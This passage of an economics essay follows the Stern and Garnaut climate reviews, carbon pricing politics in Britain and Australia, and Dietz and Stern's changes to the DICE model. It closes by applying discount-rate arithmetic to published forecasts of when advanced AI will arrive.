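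By then the parties no longer agreed on the Act. On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, arguing that it had made energy more expensive. May called the pledge a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, the Conservatives' main rival on the right, also wants to abandon net zero. The parties are competing over climate policy again, as they did in 2006, but the Conservatives and Reform UK are now competing to weaken it.

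That reversal supports Carter and Jacobs's view that party competition mattered more than any report. The Conservatives have dropped their support for a law that almost all their MPs once accepted, even though Britain's economists have not decided since 2006 that inaction is cheap, and low-carbon power costs far less than Stern's team expected. Politicians are also referring to the Review less. Its twentieth anniversary falls on 30 October 2026, and members of Stern's team have marked it with their article in Prospect. Labour has a large majority in the Commons, so the Conservatives have little chance of repealing the Act before the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

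## Australia's Garnaut Review and the response of other governments

On 30 April 2007, six months after the Stern Review was published, Kevin Rudd and Australia's state and territory governments commissioned the Garnaut Review as an Australian counterpart. Rudd led the Labor opposition at the time, so the review began without the support of the national government, John Howard's conservative coalition. Labor won the election that November, and Rudd's new government joined the review.

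They chose Ross Garnaut, an economist who had advised the Labor prime minister Bob Hawke in the 1980s and later served as ambassador to China. One newspaper called him "our Stern" in a headline. In a lecture five days after the election, Garnaut (2008) described part of his task as finding policies that would let living standards keep rising while the country cut emissions and adapted to unavoidable warming. He handed over his final report on 30 September 2008, as news arrived of the largest one-day points fall in the New York Stock Exchange's history.

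### Four kinds of cost

Stern had asked whether the world as a whole would gain from cutting emissions. In *Climate Change and the Australian Agricultural and Resource Industries*, Garnaut (2009) explained that he had to answer the more complicated question of whether Australia would gain from doing its share of a global effort, and how strong an effort would suit it best. Australia produces only 1 or 2 percent of the world's emissions, so its cuts alone would do almost nothing for its climate. He thought acting before other countries made sense only as a temporary step towards a global agreement.

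Garnaut divided the costs of climate change into four types. Type 1 is market losses that economists can measure fairly precisely, and Type 2 is market losses they can only approximate. Type 3 is the extra harm from the chance that outcomes are much worse than the middle estimate, which people would pay to insure against. Type 4 is harm outside markets, such as the loss of the Great Barrier Reef.

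Garnaut put only the first two types into his economic model, which ran to 2100 and used the midpoint of the range of possible climates. He discussed the other two, and everything after 2100, only in words. Stern's team had run nearly all of this through PAGE2002 and reported a single percentage. Market effects alone produced only about 2 points of their 11 percent loss, so Garnaut's model left out most of what had made Stern's total large. His result therefore doesn't depend on a guess about damage at 7°C of warming, but readers have to judge the value of the omitted benefits themselves.

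Even so, his estimate of market damage was high. According to Footprint News, his modelling put Australia's gross national product (GNP), the total income of its residents, about 10 percent lower in 2100 if the world did nothing. The average world loss in Stern's model for that year is below 3 percent, even with health, ecosystems and catastrophe included. The estimates differ partly because Garnaut expected emissions to grow much faster. He thought Stern and the IPCC had underestimated the Asian boom, especially in China, and his business-as-usual path was close to the highest of the IPCC's scenarios.

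Australia is also unusually exposed to climate change. Many of its farms are already close to being too hot and too dry for farming. In the south, each degree of warming reduces the water running into rivers by about 15 percent. Garnaut also counted losses through trade, because a hotter climate would slow growth in Asia and lower the price of Australian exports. He calculated that the coal industry would lose the most from this effect.

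### Discount rates and extinction

Scarborough (2011), in *Intergenerational equity and the social discount rate*, reports that Garnaut used a pure time preference of 0.05 percent, half of Stern's. Garnaut expected Australian income per person to grow by 1.3 percent a year and tried values of 1 and 2 for η, the elasticity of marginal utility. With these values, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 1.35 percent (0.05 + 1 × 1.3) and 2.65 percent (0.05 + 2 × 1.3). The Australian government's standard rate for appraising policies was 7 percent.

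In *The Garnaut Review 2011*, Garnaut (2011) recalls explaining this choice to a parliamentary committee that included Julia Gillard, by then prime minister. He told them that if they used the share market's rate to assess a policy that brought large benefits now but caused human extinction in half a century, the calculation would favour the policy. Gillard laughed and said the committee was unanimously against extinction.

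The arithmetic supports him. The last column of the table below shows how much of the total present value of income comes after the fiftieth year if income grows by 1.3 percent a year forever.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in a century | Share of all future income that comes after year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | $259 | 98% |
| 2.65% | $71 | 51% |
| 7% | $0.91 | 6% |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, a policy that raised incomes by a little over 6 percent for fifty years and then caused human extinction would pass a cost-benefit test that counts only income. To pass at 2.65 percent, the policy would have to double incomes, and at 1.35 percent it would have to multiply them by about forty.

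In slides from 2015, *Economic Analysis Versus Business Rent-seeking*, Garnaut defended a hybrid approach to discounting. It used low, ethical rates to compare people's consumption at different dates, and a business return of 4 percent for the investment that emission cuts displace. This partly meets Nordhaus's objection that money spent on emission cuts could earn more elsewhere. Garnaut also reported that his conclusions held across the range of rates he considered suitable, including the interest rate on a rich country's government bonds. His first update paper in 2011, *Weighing the costs and benefits of climate change action*, defended the rates again and argued that uncertainty about the climate strengthened the case for action.

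### 450 or 550 parts per million

Garnaut compared two targets for greenhouse gas concentrations, 550 ppm and 450 ppm. Under the weaker target, 550 ppm, with Australia doing its share, national income would grow more slowly until 2050, by a little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Income in 2050 would be about 4 percent lower than otherwise, so Australians would reach a given standard of living roughly three years later. After 2050, the avoided damage would speed growth up again, and Crikey reported that GNP in 2100 would be higher with the policy than without it. In another model, described in an IPCC document, world GDP was also lower in 2050 and higher in 2100 under both targets.

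In 2011 Garnaut wrote that the measured market benefits up to 2100 had fallen just short of the costs. His case for acting therefore rested on things he had not measured: nature, health, insurance against disaster, and the lives of people after 2100.

The stricter target of 450 ppm would cost an extra 0.7 to 0.9 percent of GNP in present value, depending on the discount rate, according to Footprint News. In a passage quoted in New Matilda's *What is the Future Worth?* (2008), Garnaut asked whether the insurance, the non-market benefits and the gains after 2100 justified paying "less than 1 per cent of GNP" over the century. He thought they did. The article called it absurd to hesitate over giving up so little.

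Crikey pointed out that, by Garnaut's figures, warming in 2050 would be only 0.1°C lower on the 450 path than on the 550 path (1.6 to 2.1°C compared with 1.7 to 2.2°C). The benefit lies mostly in the long run and in the worst cases. By the Hadley Centre estimates that Stern used, moving from 550 to 450 ppm reduces the chance of eventually passing 5°C from 7 percent to 1 percent. If that were the only benefit, and its timing did not matter, paying 0.8 percent of income for it would be worthwhile as long as 5°C of warming cost Australia more than about 13 percent of its income. That threshold seems low, given that Garnaut's model already showed a 10 percent market loss in 2100, though discounting would raise it because much of the harm comes later.

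Garnaut made Australia's targets depend on what other countries agreed to do. Mondaq's *Garnaut Climate Change Review* (2008) summarises them.

| International outcome | Cut by 2020, from 2000 | Cut by 2050, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Global agreement on 450 ppm | 25% | 90% |
| Global agreement on 550 ppm | 10% | 80% |
| No comprehensive agreement | 5% | not set |

The government's goal at the time was a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2050. Environmental groups welcomed the 450 ppm target but attacked the fallbacks, and the writer Clive Hamilton complained that Garnaut had revealed Australia's bargaining position before the negotiations began. Garnaut's last chapter was much less cautious than his targets. In a passage reproduced by Martin (2008), he wrote that the consequences of failing to cut emissions would "haunt humanity until the end of time".

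Australian Treasury officials modelled the cost of emission cuts but did not take Garnaut's insurance argument any further. In its October 2008 report, the Treasury accepted that early global action provides insurance against irreversible change, and wrote that the insurance value of 450 ppm "warrants further analysis". A Treasury speech the next month, *The Economic Costs of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, started from the presumption that the world would eventually act decisively, since the alternative was to assume that it would drift into catastrophe. When officials modelled a carbon price in 2011, in *Framework for analysis*, they again counted only the costs and told readers to weigh them against other people's work on the damage, so the figures that ministers had to defend in public were all costs.

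### From emissions trading to the carbon price

Before the 2007 election, both main parties promised an emissions trading scheme. Garnaut said in a lecture that Crikey published that neither party was proposing one by 2010.

Rudd's government published its plan in December 2008. It set a target of cutting emissions by 5 to 15 percent by 2020 and promised free permits to coal-fired power stations and to exporters with high emissions. Garnaut objected to much of this. He accepted some help for exporters until other countries acted, because an exporter cannot raise its prices when its foreign rivals pay nothing for carbon. But a power station can pass most of the cost on to its customers, and he thought the owners of a coal plant that lost value had no better claim to compensation than other investors whose businesses had become outdated.

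The Senate rejected the scheme in August 2009. Malcolm Turnbull, the opposition leader, then negotiated a deal to pass it in return for more generous help to industry. His party replaced him on 1 December with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme and won the leadership by a single vote. The next day the Senate rejected the scheme again, by 41 votes to 33. Two of Turnbull's colleagues voted with the government, while the five Greens voted against because they considered the targets too weak and the compensation too large. With the Greens' support, the scheme would have passed by 38 to 36.

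Rudd shelved the scheme in April 2010, and his party replaced him with Gillard in June. She promised during the election campaign that August not to introduce a carbon tax. The election left her without a majority, so she needed the Greens and several independents to govern. They set up the committee that Garnaut advised, and the government commissioned him to update his review.

In his report of 31 May 2011, Garnaut recommended a fixed carbon price for three years, starting at A$26 a ton, followed by emissions trading. He expected the price to raise about A$11.5 billion in its first year and wanted most of the money to go to households. Parliament passed a very similar design that November, and from 1 July 2012 large emitters paid A$23 a ton. The government used much of the revenue to cut income tax and increase pensions.

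Supporters often described the carbon price as insurance. The Conversation's *The carbon tax* cited a Treasury estimate that cutting emissions to 80 percent below their 2000 level would leave the economy 2.8 percent smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise be. That would reduce annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points over 38 years.

### What the price did to emissions

Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University studied the carbon price's effect on electricity, the source of most of the emissions the price covered. They found that on the grid serving the eastern states, demand fell by 3.8 percent, emissions per unit of power by 4.6 percent, and total emissions by 8.2 percent in the two years of the price compared with the two years before.

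Most of that fall had other causes, such as new wind farms, rooftop solar panels and factory closures. O'Gorman and Jotzo estimated how customers would respond to higher electricity prices and how much the carbon price would shift generation from coal to gas and hydroelectric plants. They attributed a cut of 11 to 17 million tons over the two years to the carbon price, or 3 to 6 percent of the grid's emissions and 1 to 2 percent of Australia's. They also found that the carbon price had raised household electricity prices by about 10 percent.

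The carbon price had a real but small effect. O'Gorman and Jotzo thought it had done little to change investment, because companies expected the next government to abolish it. They had little reason to build a gas plant that would run for thirty years because of a tax that might last only two. Australia's experience therefore shows how existing power stations respond to a carbon price, but it is weak evidence of what a lasting price would achieve.

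### The repeal and what followed

Abbott presented the 2013 election as a vote on the carbon tax and won. He told voters that repeal would save the average household A$550 a year. The Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal on 17 July 2014, and emissions from the eastern electricity grid rose again over the following year. Abbott's government replaced the tax with an A$2.55 billion fund that paid companies to cut emissions.

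In 2011 Garnaut accused the part of big business active in the debate of acting as a "spoiler", and warned that if the attempt at carbon pricing failed, Australia would face a long period of "policy incoherence and instability". In slides from 2015, he described how business lobbying had eclipsed economic analysis.

He was explaining the defeat of his own proposal, and lobbying was only one of its causes. Electricity bills had already risen steeply before 2012, mainly because of spending on power lines, and the carbon price added to them. Abbott could also attack Gillard for breaking her promise, whatever the economic modelling showed. The Greens' votes against the 2009 scheme mattered too, although Abbott could have tried to repeal that scheme as well.

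Parliament abolished the carbon price after political support for climate action had fallen, not because anyone had found a serious mistake in Garnaut's calculations. Support fell over the same years in which Garnaut became more confident in the climate science, moving from "on a balance of probabilities" in his first review to "beyond reasonable doubt" in his second. Economists can help a government that already wants to act to choose a target and a cheap way of meeting it, but their estimates give voters little reason to keep a policy when the cost appears on every electricity bill and most of the benefit comes after 2050. In Britain, by contrast, both main parties wanted credit for the Climate Change Act, and hardly any MPs voted against it.

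The affected industries also had a stronger position in Australia, which is one of the world's largest coal exporters and then generated most of its electricity from coal. Garnaut's finding that the coal industry would suffer most from slower growth in Asia did not win its support. Coal companies would have paid the carbon price immediately, while the loss of Asian customers was decades away and depended on what other countries did.

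Australia has since returned to something like a carbon price. In 2016 the coalition government introduced the Safeguard Mechanism, which sets an emissions limit, called a baseline, for each site that emits more than 100,000 tons a year. The early baselines were so loose that they had little effect. Anthony Albanese's Labor government tightened them from July 2023, so that they fall by 4.9 percentage points a year and will be about a third lower by 2030. A site that exceeds its baseline has to buy credits, and one that stays below it can sell them.

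The mechanism covers about 220 mines, gas plants, smelters and other sites, which produce a little under 30 percent of the country's emissions. In practice it leaves out electricity, where the government relies mainly on support for wind, solar and storage. Firms pay only for emissions above their baseline, so most pay far less than they would have under Gillard's scheme. They still save the full price of a credit for each ton they cut. The lower cost probably helps explain why the policy has survived a change of government.

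Labor also legislated a 43 percent cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2030 and net zero by 2050, and in September 2025 it set a target of a 62 to 70 percent cut by 2035. Both parties in the conservative coalition abandoned net zero two months later.

### Washington, Brussels, Beijing and Delhi

Outside Britain and Australia, the Stern Review's influence is much harder to trace. In the United States, a spokeswoman for the White House Council on Environmental Quality said that the government had already produced plenty of economic analysis of climate change and that Stern's was another contribution. Stern testified to the Senate's energy committee in February 2007, but George W. Bush's administration continued to reject mandatory limits on emissions.

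The clearest American connection to the Stern Review is a shared model, PAGE2002. In 2010, under Barack Obama, federal agencies averaged its results with those of two other models to calculate an official social cost of carbon. They discounted the damage at 2.5, 3 and 5 percent, all well above Stern's 1.4 percent, and arrived at a central figure of $21 per ton of CO2. Hope had built PAGE2002 before Stern's team adopted it, so the agencies' use of it does not show that the Review persuaded them.

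European officials received the Review much more warmly. The European Commission said that it made a clear case for action, and in January 2007 cited Stern's work on the cost of inaction when it proposed cutting the European Union's emissions by at least 20 percent by 2020. European leaders adopted that target in March. Stern gave the Commission a well-known authority to quote in support of a target it was already preparing, but the citation is weak evidence that the Review changed the decision. European governments had backed a 2°C limit since 1996, and the Commission had its own estimate of the cost of action, about 0.5 percent of world GDP a year up to 2030.

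Claims that the Review influenced China and India are mostly unsupported. Stern's team consulted officials in both countries while preparing it, but China had set its main target of that period, a 20 percent cut in the energy used per unit of GDP, in March 2006, seven months before publication. When the Chinese government launched its national climate programme in June 2007, Ma Kai, the head of its planning commission, took nearly the opposite view to Stern's, saying that restricting the development of poor countries would do more harm than climate change itself.

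India's government concentrated on fairness between countries. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised in June 2007 that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of rich countries, and the national plan of June 2008 started from the principle that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere. Neither position depends on a comparison of global costs and losses, so Indian officials could accept all the Stern Review's figures and still insist that the countries which had caused most of the warming should pay to stop it.

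## Stern's later case for managing risk instead of balancing costs and benefits

Stern's team warned readers against taking its model literally. Only one of the thirteen chapters in the first half of the Stern Review deals with integrated assessment models, and the team wrote in the postscript that the modelling was not its "first or most important argument". Many readers missed this, partly because the summary emphasized the loss of 5 to 20 percent. After 2007 Stern relied on that figure less and less. He argued that governments should decide how much risk of extreme warming to accept, then find the cheapest way to stay within that limit.

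### Targets before prices

In his January 2008 lecture to the American Economic Association, Stern called the direct comparison of risks and costs the "main plank" of his case and treated damage models as supporting evidence. He compared damage models with the computer models economists use to study trade, which have much firmer foundations. Even so, most economists would not base the case for a trade policy on those trade models. Economists rely more on theory, history and studies of particular countries.

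Stern also thought economists were applying cost-benefit analysis to a problem it was not designed for. A planner who appraises a bridge can treat wages, prices and interest rates as fixed, because one bridge hardly affects them. Climate policy may determine whether whole regions stay habitable, so wages, prices and interest rates depend on which policy is chosen. Stern had helped develop the standard methods, and he wanted economists to go back to the principles behind them.

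Stern himself starts with the odds of dangerous warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases. He judged from the Hadley Centre's estimates that the world should accept 550 ppm at most, and preferably less than 500. A concentration target implies a path for emissions. Stopping at 550 ppm would require the world to emit about 30 percent less in 2050 than in 2000, and stopping at 450 ppm would require about 70 percent less. The carbon price is then the cost of cutting the last ton that the path requires. For 2030, when emissions would have to be about 20 billion tons below business as usual, Stern put that price at around €30 per ton of CO2.

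If economists knew everything about costs and damage, they could start from either the price or the target and reach the same policy. When they are uncertain, errors in the two methods have different consequences. A price based on too low an estimate of damage lets greenhouse gases build up, and the harm rises steeply and may be irreversible. A target that is too strict wastes money, but the world still gets cleaner air and more forest. Stern kept the social cost of carbon as a check on the target. If it differed greatly from the cost of cutting the last ton of emissions, governments should reconsider the target.

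Barker (2008), in *The Economics of Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change*, treated the move from cost-benefit analysis to risk analysis as more evidence that traditional equilibrium economics had failed. He also noted that governments and the public had accepted the Review as mainstream economics, although it was a radical departure in some respects. Weitzman had noticed this too and thought it misleading.

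By 2013 Stern believed that he had underestimated the risks in the Review, as BusinessGreen's *Nicholas Stern* reported under the headline "I got it wrong on climate change". He said the planet was absorbing less carbon and was on track to warm by 4°C. In a paper that year in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, he argued that the models understated the danger. Climate scientists left out some feedbacks that they could not yet quantify, such as thawing permafrost, and economists then added damage formulas that implied only modest economic losses from even extreme warming. Economists also assumed that warming could not slow the economy's underlying growth, as was also assumed in PAGE2002, the Review's own model.

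### Three changes to Nordhaus's model

Dietz and Stern tested these criticisms in 2015 by altering DICE. They kept the discounting that Nordhaus was then using, with δ at 1.5 percent and η at 1.5, which gives a discount rate of 4.5 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Any support their results give for deeper emissions cuts therefore does not depend on Stern's views on future generations.

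Dietz and Stern first changed how DICE models growth. In the standard version, climate damage mainly reduces output in the year it occurs. Long-run growth comes from productivity improvements that the modeller sets in advance, so warming cannot slow them. Dietz and Stern tried two alternatives. In one, damage equal to 4 percent of output also destroys 1.2 percent of the capital stock, for instance when storms wreck roads or the sea forces people to abandon a port. Firms learn by investing, so the economy loses know-how along with the capital.

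In the other version, the same damage lowers productivity by 0.2 percent, and the loss carries over into later years. Fifty years of such losses would reduce productivity by almost 10 percent if nothing made up for them.

Next they made damage rise faster with temperature, using a formula that Weitzman had proposed in 2012:

D = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + aT² + bT^6.754)

Here D is the share of output lost, T is warming in degrees and a is about 0.0028. In standard DICE b is zero, and the world loses half its output only at roughly 18°C of warming. Weitzman chose b so that the world loses half its output at 6°C. Dietz and Stern also tried a steeper curve that reaches the same loss at 4°C. The table applies the formula to each case.

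| Warming | Standard DICE | Half of output lost at 6°C | Half of output lost at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 5°C | 7% | 25% | 81% |
| 6°C | 9% | 50% | 94% |

No one has data on the lower rows. Dietz and Stern point out that the world has probably not been regularly 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times for at least 10 million years, so a loss of only 4 percent is no better supported than a loss of half. This is a fair criticism of the standard curve, but it isn't evidence for the steepest one. At 3°C the steepest curve already implies a loss of 14 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in Barrage and Nordhaus's recent version of DICE.

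In the model, these two changes alone can remove the usual reason for discounting, which is that later generations will be richer. In standard DICE, people in 2205 consume more than 15 times as much as people in 2005, even if nobody limits emissions. Damage to growth reduces this to 13.3 times in the capital version and 11.4 times in the productivity version. If half of output is lost at 6°C, the figures fall to 8.3 and 5.8. With the steepest curve, living standards peak before 2100 and end up around or below today's.

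Finally, Dietz and Stern replaced DICE's single climate sensitivity of 3°C with 500 random draws from a distribution based on the IPCC's 2013 report. The distribution has an average of 2.9°C and a fat tail, though a thinner one than Weitzman used for his dismal theorem. Under their formula, the sensitivity has about a 0.35 percent chance of exceeding 10°C, a third of Weitzman's estimate.

The next table shows the resulting policies. Dietz and Stern gave most of their prices per ton of carbon in 2005 dollars, and the table converts them to 2012 dollars per ton of CO2.

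| Version of DICE | Best cut in 2015 | Best cut in 2055 | Price in 2015 | Price in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 27% | $14 | $22 |
| Capital damage, standard curve | 20% | 47% | $22 | $53 |
| Capital damage, half lost at 6°C | 25% | 63% | $32 | $82 |
| Capital damage, half lost at 4°C | 39% | 99% | $72 | $187 |
| Productivity damage, standard curve | 26% | 59% | $34 | $79 |
| Productivity damage, half lost at 6°C | 31% | 74% | $46 | $113 |
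| Productivity damage, half lost at 4°C | 48% | 100% | $103 | $260 |

Dietz and Stern recommended a carbon price of $32 to $103 for 2015, rising to between $82 and $260 within two decades. They left out the two cases that combine damage to growth with the standard damage curve, which would have lowered the bottom of the 2015 range to $22. At the recommended prices, expected warming stays between about 1.5 and 2°C, compared with a peak of around 3.5°C under the best policy in standard DICE.

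Making climate sensitivity random matters less than the other two changes. It raises the 2015 price by about 11 percent when half of output is lost at 6°C, and by 29 to 41 percent with the steepest damage curve, but lowers it by 7 or 8 percent with the standard curve. More than half of the draws are below 3°C, and the few very hot ones outweigh them only if damage climbs steeply. In this model, a fat tail of temperatures therefore justifies deep cuts only if the modeller also assumes that high temperatures are ruinous.

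The article is a good answer to the claim that only a near-zero δ can justify strong action, but it is much less useful for setting a carbon price. The highest price it recommends for 2015 is about three times the lowest, and to choose within that range a government would have to decide how much warming would destroy half the economy. The share of damage that falls on productivity is equally uncertain. Dietz and Stern chose 5 percent, while other researchers had tried values from 1 to 100 percent. They called their study preliminary and advised caution about the highest prices, because DICE includes no extra cost for changing an economy quickly.

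### The limit and its price

In 2017 Stern and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz led an international commission of economists on carbon prices. The commission started from the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2°C and asked what price would help governments meet it. It recommended $40 to $80 per ton of CO2 by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030. These prices are lower than most of Dietz and Stern's for 2035, partly because DICE relies on the carbon price alone to cut emissions, while the commission expected governments to use other policies as well, such as building standards, public transport and support for research.

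Stern and Stiglitz defended this method in later papers, including one with Charlotte Taylor in 2022. They argued that standard estimates of the social cost of carbon handle extreme risk badly and neglect inequality. Emissions are also only one of several market failures. An inventor of a better battery cannot capture all the benefits, and a developer in a poor country may be unable to borrow at a reasonable rate. A carbon price equal to the damage from a ton of CO2 would not correct these problems. Britain had already replaced such a price in 2009 with carbon values based on its emissions targets.

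In 2006 Nordhaus criticized the Review's near-zero discount rate, saying that a direct temperature limit would be more transparent. Stern later took roughly that approach.

Other economists think that a limit only hides the trade-off between costs and damage. Joseph Aldy and three co-authors defended the social cost of carbon in the journal *Science* in 2021, while the Biden administration was revising the US figure. They argued that a price derived from a target cannot show whether a policy is worth its cost, because choosing the target already settles that question. A new government can also choose a different target, which changes the price.

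They are right that the trade-off remains. In his 2009 book *The Global Deal*, Stern himself asked whether people would pay 2 or 3 percent of GDP to reduce the chance of extreme warming from about 50 percent to 3 percent. (Yohe's (2010) review of the book gives the threshold as 3°C, but the odds match Stern's figures for 5°C.) Ignoring timing and every other benefit, the payment is worthwhile if 5°C of warming would cost more than about 4 to 6 percent of GDP, so hardly anyone who accepts those odds would refuse it.

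The next step, from 500 to 450 ppm, is much harder to judge. It reduces the chance of passing 5°C from 3 to 1 percent but, by Stern's estimates, raises the cost from about 2 percent of GDP to 3 or 4 percent. By the same simple test, the move is worthwhile only if 5°C would destroy at least half of GDP. Counting the lower risk of 3 or 4°C would make the stricter target look better, but any government that chooses between the two is, at least implicitly, putting a rough value on catastrophe.

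Stern replies that people can weigh such odds against a cost they can see. An estimate of the social cost of carbon contains the same judgments, but they are hidden in the values chosen for δ, η and the damage exponent. The US estimate has also been unstable, rising from $51 in early 2021 to about $190 by the end of 2023. Stern's argument is stronger for setting the overall target, because the damage estimates are too uncertain to choose between 450 and 550 ppm. But officials who set a limit should also publish the value it implies for avoiding disaster, so that others can challenge it.

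Yohe approved of the move from damage estimates to risk, but he thought Stern's plan assumed governments could write climate policy for the whole century in 2008. The plan would halve world emissions from their 1990 level by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80 percent. Yohe asked whether 80 percent would still be the right figure if fast-growing countries' emissions did not peak by Stern's proposed date of 2020. China's emissions did keep rising after 2020. Yohe wanted what the IPCC calls "iterative" risk management, in which governments adjust their policies as the science and other countries' behaviour change.

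Dietz and Stern had accepted in 2008 that the world could revise its efforts, but they still gave priority to a clear and tight target. A firm target helps a company planning a power station to last forty years. But Stern's calculations leave out the value of the flexibility that Yohe wanted. Even in the 2015 version of DICE, the imaginary planner fixes every future emission cut at the start and learns nothing about the climate afterwards.

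Yohe also doubted that the cost of cutting the last ton of emissions was any easier to estimate than the damage that ton does. Stern had relied on a study in which the consultancy McKinsey found many ways to save money by cutting emissions. Yohe reasoned that if households and firms don't take those savings, something other than price must be stopping them, so a carbon price may not change their behaviour much.

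### Climate action as a source of growth

In his 2008 lecture, Stern briefly mentioned that clean technology might set off a burst of growth. The idea has since become central to his work. Stern (2021), in *15 years on from the Stern Review*, noted that annual greenhouse-gas emissions had risen by nearly 20 percent between 2006 and 2019, and largely blamed the belief that countries must choose between climate action and prosperity. He proposed raising world investment by about 2 percent of GDP a year. He argued that this investment would first create demand and jobs, and later bring new technology, better health and higher productivity.

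Stern developed the argument in his 2025 book, *The Growth Story of the 21st Century*. In an interview for LSE's *Why climate action is the economic opportunity we must seize* (2025), he said that people should see spending on climate action as an investment, not a cost. He expected the largest gains in countries that have yet to build most of their infrastructure. Most of the roads, power stations and cities that India will have in 2050 are not yet built, so it can avoid polluting ones from the start.

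This argument depends far less on the discount rate than the Review did, because many of the benefits arrive within a decade or two. A gain of $1,000 in fifteen years is worth about $810 today at Stern's old rate of 1.4 percent and about $410 at 6 percent, a difference of a factor of two. For a loss a century away, the values at those two rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Nordhaus objected that money spent on the climate could earn more elsewhere, and Stern can now answer that clean investment itself earns a high return.

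Even as an investment, the extra 2 percent of GDP requires people to consume less or give up other projects, unless it comes from idle workers and savings. If the returns are as high as Stern expects, investors should already be competing for them. He argues that many are not because fossil-fuel subsidies exceed half a trillion dollars a year, investors earn nothing from preventing illness through cleaner air, and borrowing is expensive in poor countries. The fall in solar prices supports his argument for electricity, but for steel, cement and aviation, where clean methods still cost more, his claim that the investment will raise growth is mostly a forecast.

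Stern still makes the catastrophe argument. In the LSE interview he described the science as "much worse than we thought" when his team wrote the Review. Scientists then associated dangerous tipping points with about 4°C of warming, he said, and now associate similar dangers with 2 or 2.5°C. But he now also argues that climate action is an opportunity for growth, and the two arguments justify different policies. The prospect of growth justifies the emission cuts that pay for themselves. If a new coal plant is the cheapest way to power an Indian city, even after counting the harm from its smoke, the only reason not to build it is the damage from warming.

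## How discounting matters when the danger is near: the case of AI

Much of the quarrel over the Review comes from the hundredfold gap between the values that Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent and Weitzman's 6 percent give to a loss a century away. The gap shrinks quickly as the loss comes closer. For a loss t years ahead, the ratio of the two present values is

e^(−0.014t) ÷ e^(−0.06t) = e^(0.046t)

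At 20 years this is only 2.5, and at 10 years it is 1.6.

Weitzman's example, in which the world pays 1 percent of GDP now to avoid losing 5 percent later, shows how much the timing of a loss can matter. If the loss is a century away, each dollar spent returns about ten cents under his "trio of twos" discounting values. If it is 20 years away, each dollar returns $2.25 under his values and $4.90 under Stern's, so both economists would pay. They disagree only if the loss is more than about 40 years away. If the policy avoids a loss of only 1.5 percent of GDP, its benefits are worth less than its cost under Weitzman's values whenever the loss is more than ten years away.

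### When advanced AI may arrive

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that by some point in 2027 a leading AI company would probably rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

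Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4 percent. That is a reason both to revise the forecast and to trust the model less.

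Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report. OpenAI published more detailed data on its own models the same month and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

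Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Surveys give later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the group AI Impacts of 1,580 AI researchers, who answered in December 2024. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference, so neither date deserves much confidence.

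The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Including the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century moves the experts' median from 2050 to roughly 2057.

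The table counts from 2026 and applies the two discount rates to $1,000 of damage in each year.

| Forecast | Year | Value at 1.4% | Value at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace human AI researchers | 2027 | $986 | $942 | 1.05 |
| Hassabis, later end of his range | 2029 | $959 | $835 | 1.15 |
| Expert panel, 25% chance by | 2039 | $834 | $458 | 1.8 |
| Surveyed researchers, every task | 2042 | $799 | $383 | 2.1 |
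| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | $745 | $284 | 2.6 |
| Expert panel's median | 2050 | $715 | $237 | 3.0 |
| Expert panel, 75% chance by | 2065 | $579 | $96 | 6.0 |
| Surveyed researchers, every occupation | 2098 | $365 | $13 | 27 |

The slower forecasts are also older. The expert panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. Its members predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This record favours dates earlier than 2050, but 18 months of progress on tests is weak evidence about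 when AI will do every professional's job.

All of these dates are for when AI might reach a capability, but it could do great harm before it matches people at everything, decades afterwards, or never.

### Counting only people who are alive now

If a catastrophe comes within ten or twenty years, most of its victims are already alive. An economist can then make a case for precautions without deciding how to value future generations, by multiplying people's risk of death by the value of a statistical life.

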